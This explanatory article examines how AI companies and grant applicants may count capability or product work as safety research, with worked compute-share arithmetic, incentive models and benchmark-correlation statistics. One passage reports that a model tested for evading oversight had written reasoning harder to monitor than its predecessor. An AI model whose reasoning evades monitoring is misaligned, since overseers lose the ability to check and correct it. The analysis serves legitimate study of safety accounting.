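# Relabeling capability and product work as AI safety research in corporate and grant reporting

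## What relabeling means and which work is hard to classify

AI companies publish figures on how much of their computing power, staff and research goes to safety, and outside researchers apply for grants that funders set aside for safety work. In both cases, someone has to decide which work counts as safety. Relabeling means reporting work as safety when its main purpose or effect is to improve capability, reliability or product quality.

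Suppose a team spends six months reducing how often a company's chatbot states false facts. Customers had complained about the errors, so the company could report the work as product improvement. The team used better training data, which also raised the model's scores on general knowledge tests, so the company could report it as capability work. More accurate answers also reduce harm to people who ask the chatbot medical questions, so it could count as safety work too. All three descriptions are true. If the company publishes only a total for safety, an outsider can't tell whether it includes this project.

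The vocabulary for sorting such work is fairly simple, even where the sorting isn't.

| Kind of work | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work | Makes AI systems able to do more, or makes the next system faster or cheaper to build | A more efficient training algorithm |
| Product-quality work | Makes a system more useful or dependable for customers | Better instruction-following, fewer factual errors |
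| Safety research | Aims to reduce harm from AI systems beyond what ordinary capability progress would achieve | Studying whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Safeguard operations | Runs monitors, filters and misuse classifiers on systems in use, as distinct from researching new ones | A filter that blocks requests for weapon designs |
| Dual-purpose work | Advances both safety and capability, so that its label depends on a counting rule | Training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers |

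Whether a project counts as safety research depends largely on whether its benefits go "beyond what ordinary capability progress would achieve". If next year's larger model would make fewer factual errors anyway, a project that achieves the same reduction a few months earlier has a weak claim to be safety research, even if the reduction is welcome.

### The word "safetywashing"

Critics usually call relabeling "safetywashing", a broader term that spread in the early 2020s through posts on online forums where people discuss AI risk. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product seem better for the environment than it is. One reader recalled hearing the word among AI-ethics researchers in 2018, so the posts may have popularised it rather than coined it.

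The stock example of greenwashing is the hotel card that asks guests to reuse their towels and saves the hotel money on laundry. One of the forum posters guessed that such cards help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up care about the environment. An AI company can likewise do some good with work that it oversells, and the people overselling it can believe what they say.

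The posts applied the word "safetywashing" to many kinds of conduct. A company might set up a safety team and give it no power, adopt whichever theory of safety is most convenient, or say "safety" when it means a chatbot that avoids insults. In a narrower sense, safetywashing is presenting work or results as safety progress when they do not improve safety more than they improve capability. A later benchmark study looks for this using a "capabilities correlation", the rank correlation across models between scores on a safety benchmark and a general capability score.

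Relabeling means counting capability or product work as AI safety research in a reported figure or funding claim, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. A company that gives its safety team no power but keeps accurate accounts may well be safetywashing, but it isn't relabeling.

### False statements, loose categories and sincere disagreement

People who accuse a developer of relabeling often run together complaints that call for different evidence.

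A company makes a false statement if it defines safety research and then reports that this work used 20% of its research computing when its job records show 8%. An auditor with those records could prove the error, and internal emails might prove that someone knew the figure was wrong.

A category is loose if the company reports 20% as safety work but never defines safety, or defines it broadly enough to include work on the chatbot's tone of voice. Every number may be correct, but a reader who pictures researchers studying deceptive models will still be misled. Critics can reasonably object to a loose category, but it doesn't show that anyone lied.

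Or the two sides may disagree about what makes AI safer. The company defines its terms and counts honestly, but the critic thinks the work it counted does nothing for safety, or does harm by speeding up development. Job records cannot settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on how one expects AI systems to go wrong.

Motive is a poor guide for telling these apart. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a November 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, discussed the big American developers' warnings about AI risk. He thought many of their views were "very genuinely held", and he also saw a commercial interest. A company can likewise sincerely hold a theory of safety and prefer it partly because it makes the accounts look better.

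### Five kinds of contested work

Developers call a chatbot's confident factual errors hallucinations, and there is a reasonable case for treating them as a safety matter. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named unreliability and dishonesty among the ways AI behaviour already departs from what its creators intend. Paul Christiano, who worked on training methods at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, offers a way to narrow the claim. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he was most interested in failures where researchers have good reason to believe that a model "knows" something it is not telling them. He was willing to include mundane untruths if someone could clearly identify them as alignment problems, meaning failures of the system to do what its designers want.

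This splits the chatbot project in two. If a model misstates a drug dose because its training data lacked the dose, supplying the missing knowledge is capability or product work. If the model internally represents the right dose but gives a wrong one, perhaps because human raters liked confident answers, research on that fault could matter for later systems whose answers nobody can easily check. Most projects to reduce hallucinations probably contain some of each. A company that puts the whole project under "safety" is using a loose category, unless it had promised to count more narrowly.

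Instruction-following raises the same difficulty. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and presented it as its best-aligned system yet. According to Tom's Hardware, the company's own tests suggested that Astra was much better at following instructions and respecting boundaries, and in one internal test of computer use, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4%. Customers want these improvements as much as safety researchers do. But when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it also found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a change few customers would notice. Because a model can behave better while becoming harder to oversee, better behaviour is weak evidence about its overall safety.

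Security engineering protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, from theft, which clearly matters for safety. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quoted Christiano's worry that if a company delayed a very powerful system for safety reasons, thieves might take the system or the techniques for building it. But a company with no interest in AI risk would still protect the weights, because they are its most valuable trade secret. Anthropic listed security with governance, hiring and partnerships, separately from its research, which seems right. A company can reasonably count security in its total safety spending if it lists it on a separate line. Counting it as safety *research* inflates the research total, however valuable the security work is.

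Dangerous-capability testing has a clear purpose, but it can be hard to classify because of how the tests might be used later. Testers check whether a model could, for instance, help an attacker break into a computer network, and the results inform decisions about release. Automatically scored hacking problems are also good training material, and if the company trains its next model on them, the testing team has contributed to capability.

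*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by limiting the computing that goes into it. It classifies evaluations as "internal inference", which means running models for the company's own use and includes coding agents and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. The paper then divides internal inference by whether it has significant side effects on capability, so the same test can fall into either category. A company that reports a test as safety work with no use in training, and then trains on it, has made a false statement that could be detected from logs.

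The longest argument has been over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as safety research. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Anthropic noted that the AI safety community often debates whether RLHF "really" was safety research, since it also generates economic value, and replied that it was. Because Anthropic published its categories and said which one included RLHF, little in its account can be called false or vague, and the remaining dispute is almost entirely about what makes AI safer.

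### Can safety and capability research be separated?

Anthropic argues that safety and capability work are entangled, partly because a company needs strong models to study some safety problems. It says that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods only work on large models. Examples of these methods are debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback that an AI system gives based on written principles.

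Anthropic sorts its own research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes models better at any sort of task. "Alignment science" examines whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. "Alignment capabilities" research falls between the two and develops new training methods, such as RLHF, that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic conceded that these methods are often economically valuable. Its main reasons for counting them as safety research were that later work, including Constitutional AI and automated testing, would not have been possible without RLHF, and that developers have a reason to invest more in alignment research if it makes models more valuable.

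Christiano argues that researchers can't usefully study how a basic method fails until somebody has made it work. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He built RLHF partly so that he and others could work on fixing its flaws. He also thought it had sped up AI progress only slightly, because RLHF did not yet matter much commercially and training on examples to imitate worked nearly as well. In a footnote he added much later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

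In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic disputed Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier, and in the critic's view RLHF was almost the only thing that separated it from GPT-3. The critic guessed that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, which would mean that a safety team had removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano attributed the success to ChatGPT's conversational design, easy access and a public that had not noticed earlier progress. He thought that training on well-written sample dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF. After the critic estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one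 to four weeks.

The evidence on either side is thin, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement. Commenters compared two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and its successor trained with RLHF, but the two may also have differed in their underlying data. The critic later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as a product that failed commercially because it lacked RLHF, but relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

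The best reply to the entanglement argument holds whoever was right about ChatGPT, and even if RLHF helped safety research. If work counts as safety because later safety research needs it, then training larger models also counts, since Anthropic says safety research needs them too. But Anthropic doesn't count all such work as safety, and it classifies research on more efficient models as capabilities. Anthropic can therefore sort its projects even though it argues that safety and capabilities overlap, and a company could report the overlapping work as a separate, middle category.

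Christiano himself wrote that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work, and that researchers should justify each project by arguing that it helps with important failures. Some people go further and would leave RLHF to capability researchers, who need it for their products anyway, so that safety researchers can work on the problems it leaves unsolved. Christiano answers such arguments by saying that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters even if somebody would have done it eventually. That is fair, but it makes the label depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and the company making the guess has a stake in the answer. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's essay, objected that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or employees, who he argued all face strong pressure to accelerate.

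People who want to limit capability work have had to define it, and they resolve doubtful cases against the developer. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect metric. They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work, because companies may reframe their activities to avoid the label. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they exempt some "narrow safety" and "narrow product" work so that companies can still use computing power to improve safety and give outsiders access to their models.

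Dean and Larsen are similarly strict. Their capability category includes work with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also helps safety, so RLHF would almost certainly fall into it. They acknowledge many edge cases.

That rule suits its purpose of slowing AI development. It would undercount a company's safety work if used to measure it, and a developer could fairly object to that use. Reports should probably show dual-purpose work separately and let readers decide whether to count it as safety or capability work.

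### How a safety share is built

A safety share is the resources counted as safety divided by a stated total, over a stated period. To see how much the counting rule matters, one needs a full breakdown of a company's computing, and Dean and Larsen supply an invented one. It illustrates what a company might publish from a compute ledger, a log of its computing jobs with enough detail for an auditor to check how the company classified each. (Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a similar split between AI development, safety research and service to customers.)

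In the example, serving customers takes 19% of computing, and another 2% serves customers but produces results the company later trains on. Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, take 4%. Capabilities research takes 64%, non-capabilities research takes 4%, and 7% sits idle. If non-capabilities research is treated as safety research, the same company can report any of the following.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Safety share |
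|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research as a share of all computing | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research as a share of research computing | 4 ÷ (64 + 4) | 5.9% |
| Safeguard classifiers added to both numerator and denominator | (4 + 4) ÷ (64 + 4 + 4) | 11.1% |
| The same, with 10 points of capabilities research moved under "safety" | (4 + 4 + 10) ÷ 72 | 25% |

The figure rises from 4% to 11.1% without any project being mislabeled, because the company divides by a smaller total and then counts safeguard operations along with safety research. Both choices are defensible, and a reader who knows the rule and the breakdown can recover the 4% figure.

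The jump to 25% is relabeling if the main purpose of the reclassified work was capability. The work counts as research under either heading, so the denominator stays at 72, and each point reclassified adds about 1.4 percentage points to the safety share. The ten points that moved are less than a sixth of the company's capabilities research. Some RLHF, some work on factual accuracy and some reusable test environments might account for them, and the company could defend each reclassification individually.

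Smaller choices also affect the figures. The 2% of customer use that feeds back into training could count as service or as capability research, and adding it to the research total lowers the 5.9% to 5.7%. The length of the reporting period can matter more. Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure every two weeks, and one large training run could dominate a two-week total but barely change a yearly one.

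All these percentages describe a hypothetical company, and "non-capabilities" is only a proxy for safety. Dean and Larsen define the category as work with minimal side effects on capability, so it could include a study of how chatbots affect employment, or product work too narrow to speed up AI development. But it would exclude safety research that also makes models more useful. Safety research could therefore account for less than 4% of all the company's computing, or much more.

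## Why developers and applicants would relabel: incentive models

Whether a real developer would relabel research as safety work, as the invented company did, depends on who rewards a higher safety share and how easily they could detect the relabeling.

### Who rewards a high figure, and what they can see

Regulators could matter most because they could one day restrict companies that do too little safety work, but for now their pressure is weak. The economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, sets no amount of computing for safety research. A developer with a high safety share has a good argument against adding such a requirement.

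Some researchers will only join a company they think takes safety seriously, and they can check by asking friends who work there. Investors may read a high figure for safety research as a sign of fewer accidents and lawsuits. The financial accounts they see need not separate safety from other research. According to Gan, Anthropic wrote in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it plans computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

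The public sees whatever companies choose to publish. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to overcome this by collecting the titles of companies' research publications and using a language model to classify which were about safety. That method depends heavily on how researchers title their work.

Grantmakers give out money directly. They can read the proposal and the applicant's earlier papers, and some reject projects that would mostly speed up AI development. But the applicant knows far better than the grantmaker what the team would have done without the grant.

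Even assessors who are given confidential access may be unable to publish the evidence they see. The evaluation organisation METR saw a good deal of confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR was studying how far AI speeds up research rather than the safety share. An assessor of the safety share would probably face the same problem, since records that show whether a job was capability work also show how the company builds its models.

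Economists call this hidden information, meaning that one side of a bargain knows something the other side needs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, gives hidden information as one reason a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The other is "real ambiguity", because most research is probably a mixture of the two. An auditor with full access could overcome the hidden information and still face the ambiguity.

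Rewarding companies for a high safety share makes both problems worse. A company's staff have little reason to distort the share until money or permission depends on it. They then have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise it, which makes it a poorer guide to how much safety work the company does. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

### When relabeling pays

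Suppose a developer wants to report one more percentage point of its computing as safety. It can actually do the work, at a cost *k*, which is the value of whatever that computing would otherwise have produced. Or it can relabel a point of capability work and avoid that cost. An auditor catches the relabeling with probability *p*, and the company then pays a fine *F*. On average, relabeling costs *pF*, so it is the cheaper option whenever

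*pF* < *k*.

If *k* is $40 million and *p* is 0.1, real safety work is cheaper than relabeling only if the fine exceeds $400 million per point. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published measurements of any of the three quantities.

For a large developer, $40 million may be too low. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the registration statement Gan cites. At that rate, one percent of a year's spending is about $220 million, and with *p* still at 0.1 the fine would have to exceed $2.2 billion. Even $220 million may understate *k*. Gan infers from the same document that Anthropic sells less computing than its customers would buy to keep more for research, which suggests that it values research computing above the revenue it gives up.

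The inequality compares two ways of raising the figure, but a developer can also leave it unchanged. Relabeling is therefore worthwhile only if the expected fine is also smaller than the value of the extra point. If the only reward is a slightly better headline, a small expected fine is enough to deter a company, however expensive real safety work would be.

The chance of getting caught also varies by project. Suppose the fine is $400 million, and an auditor has a 2% chance of successfully challenging the label on an RLHF project and a 50% chance with a large training run. The expected fines are $8 million and $200 million. If real safety work costs $40 million a point, the company relabels the RLHF project but not the training run. Raising the fine to $2 billion would make relabeling the RLHF project as expensive as doing real safety work, but it would also deter honest companies from counting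 dual-purpose work that deserves the label.

### Minimum shares

Under a legal minimum, extra points earn the company nothing if it still falls short, but the point that brings it up to the minimum saves it the entire penalty.

Suppose a rule requires a 25% safety share, and a company that misses it pays $500 million. The reporting year is about to end and the company has already used its computing, so it can't do more safety work and can only change the labels. Suppose also that relabeling has a 10% chance of being detected, and that the fine if it is detected is $100 million per relabeled percentage point.

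| Honest safety share | Points to relabel | Expected fine | Net gain from relabeling | Net gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1 | $10 million | $490 million | $490 million |
| 20% | 5 | $50 million | $450 million | $90 million |
| 5% | 20 | $200 million | $300 million | $15 million |

The company at 24% gains most, and it needs to find only one point of doubtful work. The company at 5% would have to relabel projects that look much less like safety, which would make detection likelier. If its chance of getting caught rose to 30%, the expected fine would be $600 million and relabeling would no longer pay. (The sums leave out that a company caught relabeling would probably owe the $500 million as well.)

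Earlier in the year, the company can still do real safety work, which costs $40 million a point. Relabeling then saves $30 million on each point, whatever the company's starting share. The advantage of being just below the line is therefore greatest near the deadline.

If companies behave this way, reported shares will bunch just above the minimum, a pattern economists have measured among firms claiming research tax breaks. Bunching alone wouldn't prove relabeling, since a company might instead do just enough real safety work to comply.

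Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known call for a minimum in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. A share of the budget may differ a good deal from a share of computing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's point that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

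Their list of qualifying work is broad. Few people would dispute that interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and tests for dangerous capabilities belong on it. But it also includes honesty, robustness in unfamiliar situations, reducing bias, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and developers already do some of this work for their customers. A company well short of a third could close part of the gap by reading the list generously, and the wording would give it a fair case for doing so.

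Bengio and colleagues offered a way to narrow the list. They described these as problems that developers cannot solve just by training bigger models, and noted that scale improves some aspects of robustness but leaves others unchanged or makes them worse. A strict reader could count only work on the aspects that scale does not improve. But they gave no counting rule and attached no fine to their call, so in practice only reputation would have held a company to a strict reading. They separately asked regulators to require whistleblower protections and deep access for outside auditors, both of which would raise *p*.

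The AI Futures Project was more worried about relabeling. Its example would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability work. Companies would have to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code from everything they run on the safety allocation. Auditors would not have to separate safety from capability research. A company that used the safety allocation for capability research would bear the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

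In the small model, publishing the results reduces what the company gains by relabeling. If sharing them with rivals destroyed $35 million of the $40 million advantage, the company would gain only $5 million. At a 10% chance of detection, any fine above $50 million would then deter relabeling, compared with $400 million before.

I think most of the difficulty would then be in handling exceptions. Some code would reveal a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more. If the auditors refuse too often, companies may keep their production code out of safety experiments and learn less from the research about the systems they sell. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off and would start the minimum allocation at around 5%, low enough that the scheme would still be acceptable if companies spent all of it on capability. It would raise the minimum once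 the rules seemed to work.

Other proposals would reward a wider set of activities. IFP, a think tank, suggests that once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move resources into serving customers, making further automation safer or strengthening society's resilience. Such a policy would need to define what counts as each of these activities.

### When safety work also speeds up capability

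Minimum shares rest on the assumption that a percentage point of computing spent on safety does something different from a point spent on capability. Gan examines what happens when that is only partly true. In this model, a company divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan assumes a reference split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

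A regulator then tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe by moving computing into safety, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long AI progress is delayed. Gan takes the 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the main case, customers can lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months of fastest progress. If all the extra computing comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share of computing can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the risk falls to 57.7%.

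In section 6 of the paper, the regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan tries 13 sets of assumptions and measures "regret," the extra catastrophe risk that results from the regulator not knowing which set is true. In the ten sets where safety work doesn't advance capability, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points. When safety work also advances capability, regret reaches as much as 5.90 points.

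In these cases, a unit of safety computing advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does, so better models arrive sooner and customers lose less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who had known this would have used the difference to increase safety research, and this missed opportunity accounts for most of the regret. Where the side effect on capability is the only change, the risk under the same fixed shares rises only from 58.05% to 58.68%.

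Gan finds that knowing whether safety work advances capability would cut the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. This is another reason to report dual-purpose work separately. However, the figures depend on one invented scenario, as Gan makes clear.

Gan's model does not include relabeling. It assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its computing and can enforce the shares, and that the company has no aims of its own. But the same equations give a rough idea of what relabeling would do. Suppose the regulator orders a safety share of 14.5%, customers give up the extra 9.5 points, and the company uses all of them for capability research under a safety label. Capability research then actually gets 59.5% of the computing. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing, so progress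 would be about 9% faster, and the company would reach the end of the 18-month period roughly a month early.

The square-root assumption also implies that strict minimums increase the temptation to relabel. An extra percentage point of computing speeds up research about three times as much when capability research has 5% of the total as when it has 50%. If *k* rose in proportion, from $40 million to $120 million, the fine needed at a 10% chance of detection would rise to $1.2 billion. A minimum that leaves very little for capability work therefore needs much stronger enforcement than a modest one.

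### What holds relabeling back

Exposure could hurt a company that recruits and sells on its reputation for safety far more than any fine, because one relabeled project would cast doubt on everything else the company had said about safety. Some incentive models leave out this reputational damage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that an AI model's provider suffers no direct reputational loss and has no liability for accidents, because it doesn't fully control how other firms adapt and use the model. Those firms bear the losses from accidents and may pay the provider for extra safety training, so they have much more reason to care whether the training works than what share of computing the provider calls safety.

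Staff are probably a stronger check, because the people who run a relabeled project know what it was for. Suppose 20 people know, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 33%, which lowers the necessary fine from $400 million to about $120 million.

Some evidence suggests that employees will speak up. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a statement in which these workers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. But accusing one's own managers of misreporting is much harder than signing a letter alongside senior executives, and an engineer may never learn which heading the finance team used.

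How carefully auditors check depends on what they earn for it. *Both eyes open* (2023) models regulators who detect unsafe companies better than careless regulators do but cost more to run, so they do worse financially unless somebody pays them for quality. One remedy is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Another is to pay them in advance and take the money back if they let an unsafe company through. The second would be awkward to apply to relabeling, because the government can't reclaim the payment until somebody discovers the auditor's mistake.

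Legal liability raises *F*, at least where a statement is specific enough to be false. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their computing figures through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting, ideally their financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully, for fear of signing something untrue. Liability would do less to deter relabeling when the category is loosely defined.

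Companies can also choose to count conservatively. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports that Anthropic put safety at about 6% of its research computing in a sample week, and classified work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally. A company that wanted the highest possible safety figure would have classified that work as safety. This is evidence against the simplest version of the relabeling charge, though no law required a minimum safety share when Anthropic published the figure. A company that expects regulators to demand an increase in its safety share might even prefer to start from a low number.

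### Relabeling without intent

This can happen without anyone planning to deceive. Suppose a company reserves computing for safety research and a team can't get enough for its project elsewhere. The team emphasises the project's real safety benefits, and a manager approves it. The company later adds up everything that ran on the reserved computing and reports the total. Everyone involved can believe the label, but the total has grown because the label gave the project access to computing. Dean and Larsen likewise warn that companies could misclassify capability work without explicit deception.

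Honest mistakes can also inflate a small share. Suppose five of 100 equally sized projects are safety research, and reviewers misclassify 5% of the safety projects and 5% of the others. On average, they correctly keep 4.75 of the five safety projects and wrongly add 4.75 of the other 95, so the reported share is 9.5%, almost double the true one. The errors don't cancel out because far more projects can be wrongly added to the safety category than wrongly removed from it.

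Automated counting can have a similar effect. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* rounds the language model's probability for each title to a yes or a no. If the model gives each of ten mixed papers a 55% chance of being about safety, rounding counts all ten as safety, although the probabilities add up to only 5.5. If the model gives each paper a 45% chance, rounding counts none of them.

Labels also change after publication. Soni described Anthropic's result as a share of the computing it used for AI research, about 6% overall and 12% for research carried out by AI. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". This wording suggests a share of all the company's computing, and safeguard operations rather than safety research. If research takes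 55% of all computing, as in Gan's reference split, 6% of research computing would be 3.3% of the total. Neither journalist had anything obvious to gain from the change.

### How often it happens

Incentive models can show when developers and applicants would gain from relabeling, but not how often they do it. Estimating that would require knowing *k*, *p* and *F* for real companies, and how many managers would refuse to relabel even when there was something to gain. The chance of detection is especially hard to estimate because undetected cases can't be counted. If auditors found three cases, that would suggest about 30 in total if they normally caught one in ten, but only three or four if they normally caught nine in ten.

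## Benchmark statistics: do safety scores measure capability?

Outsiders can examine the test scores a company cites as evidence of safety, even though they can't count its relabeled projects. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and present the higher score as safety progress without doing any safety work.

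*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined safety benchmarks for this weakness. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They tested language models that were publicly downloadable by mid-2024, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, so the results are for models several generations old.

### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues began with 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Their method is easier to follow in a smaller example with four invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

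| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Flattery-resistance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.7 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.3 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.1 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 2.1 | 60 | 40 |

The first step is to put the capability tests on the same scale by subtracting the test's average from each model's score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Model D scored 70 on the knowledge test, 15 points above the average, and the standard deviation is 11.2, so its score becomes 1.34. Its maths score becomes 1.60.

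Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models, called the first principal component. With two tests that rise together, the weights are always equal, at 0.71 each, so D's capability score is 0.71 × (1.34 + 1.60), or 2.1. With 12 tests, those that move more closely with the others get larger weights.

In the toy table, this single score captures 92% of the variation in the two capability tests. In the real data, it captured 70.8% for 26 chat models, which have had extra training to hold conversations and follow instructions, and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have not. The study's measure of capability therefore leaves out almost 30% of the variation in chat models' test results.

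The last step compares rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on the safety test, and *n* is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1).

On the truthfulness test, B and C swap places and the other two keep theirs, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. On the flattery test, A and D swap places, the squared differences add up to 18, and the correlation is −0.8. Ren and colleagues write these as percentages, but 80% isn't a share of anything. A figure of 100% means that both rankings are the same, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. (Four models are far too few for a real study, since random rankings would give 80% or more one time in six.)

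Before calculating the correlations, the researchers reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They also ranked models by training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models, and found mostly similar results.

They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their own capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

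### Which safety scores rise with capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. The figures below are for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
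| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

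The ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI benchmarks both test machine ethics, but their scores correlate with capability in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, which increases with capability, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how models tend to behave. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations, and they argue through much of the paper that plausible reasoning about what counts as safety is a poor way to predict them.

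GPQA's creators intended it partly for experiments in scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Because GPQA is a hard science exam, scores should rise with capability. That is a reason not to present a higher score as progress on oversight, but experiments can still use GPQA to test whether non-experts can catch a model's mistakes. Ren and colleagues go further, claiming that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving capability. Their correlations can't establish that, because they come from comparing models rather than testing the methods.

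The paper's appendix includes results relevant to hallucinations and instruction-following, two of the contested kinds of work. When models answered TruthfulQA's questions in their own words, truthfulness alone had only a 32.8% correlation with capability. The correlation rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative, which rules out truthful but useless answers such as "I have no comment." On instruction-following, a benchmark of simple checkable instructions, such as word counts, had a 57.8% correlation with capability, while one in which users try to trick the model into breaking a rule had a 16.1% correlation. A company reporting progress on either problem could therefore choose a score that mostly measures capability or one that doesn't.

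Benchmarks for resistance to attack divided in a similar way. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, had an 81.5% correlation with capability. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading rewordings to ordinary language questions, had a correlation of 65.5%, but the ordinary questions already had a correlation of 61.7%, so the attacks barely changed what the test measured. Scores for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its rules, had correlations between −28.4% and −42.8%.

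Image classifiers showed the same contrast. Resistance to naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to pixel changes designed to cause errors had a correlation of −41.8%.

Misuse tests had the most negative correlations with capability. WMDP tests knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and in this study models that know less get a higher safety score. The correlations were −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0%. Negative correlations are almost automatic here, since more capable models know more about most subjects, including dangerous ones. But they mean a company can't raise its WMDP score simply by training a larger model, and they show why better scores on other safety benchmarks needn't mean that a model is safer overall.

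### Two ways to score calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. If it assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 70 should be right. Two common measures of calibration gave very different results.

Suppose a model always gives confidence *c* and a share *p* of its answers are right. The RMS calibration error, short for root mean square, is then the gap between *p* and *c*. The Brier score, which measures how far the predictions were from the outcomes, can be split into two parts:

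Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

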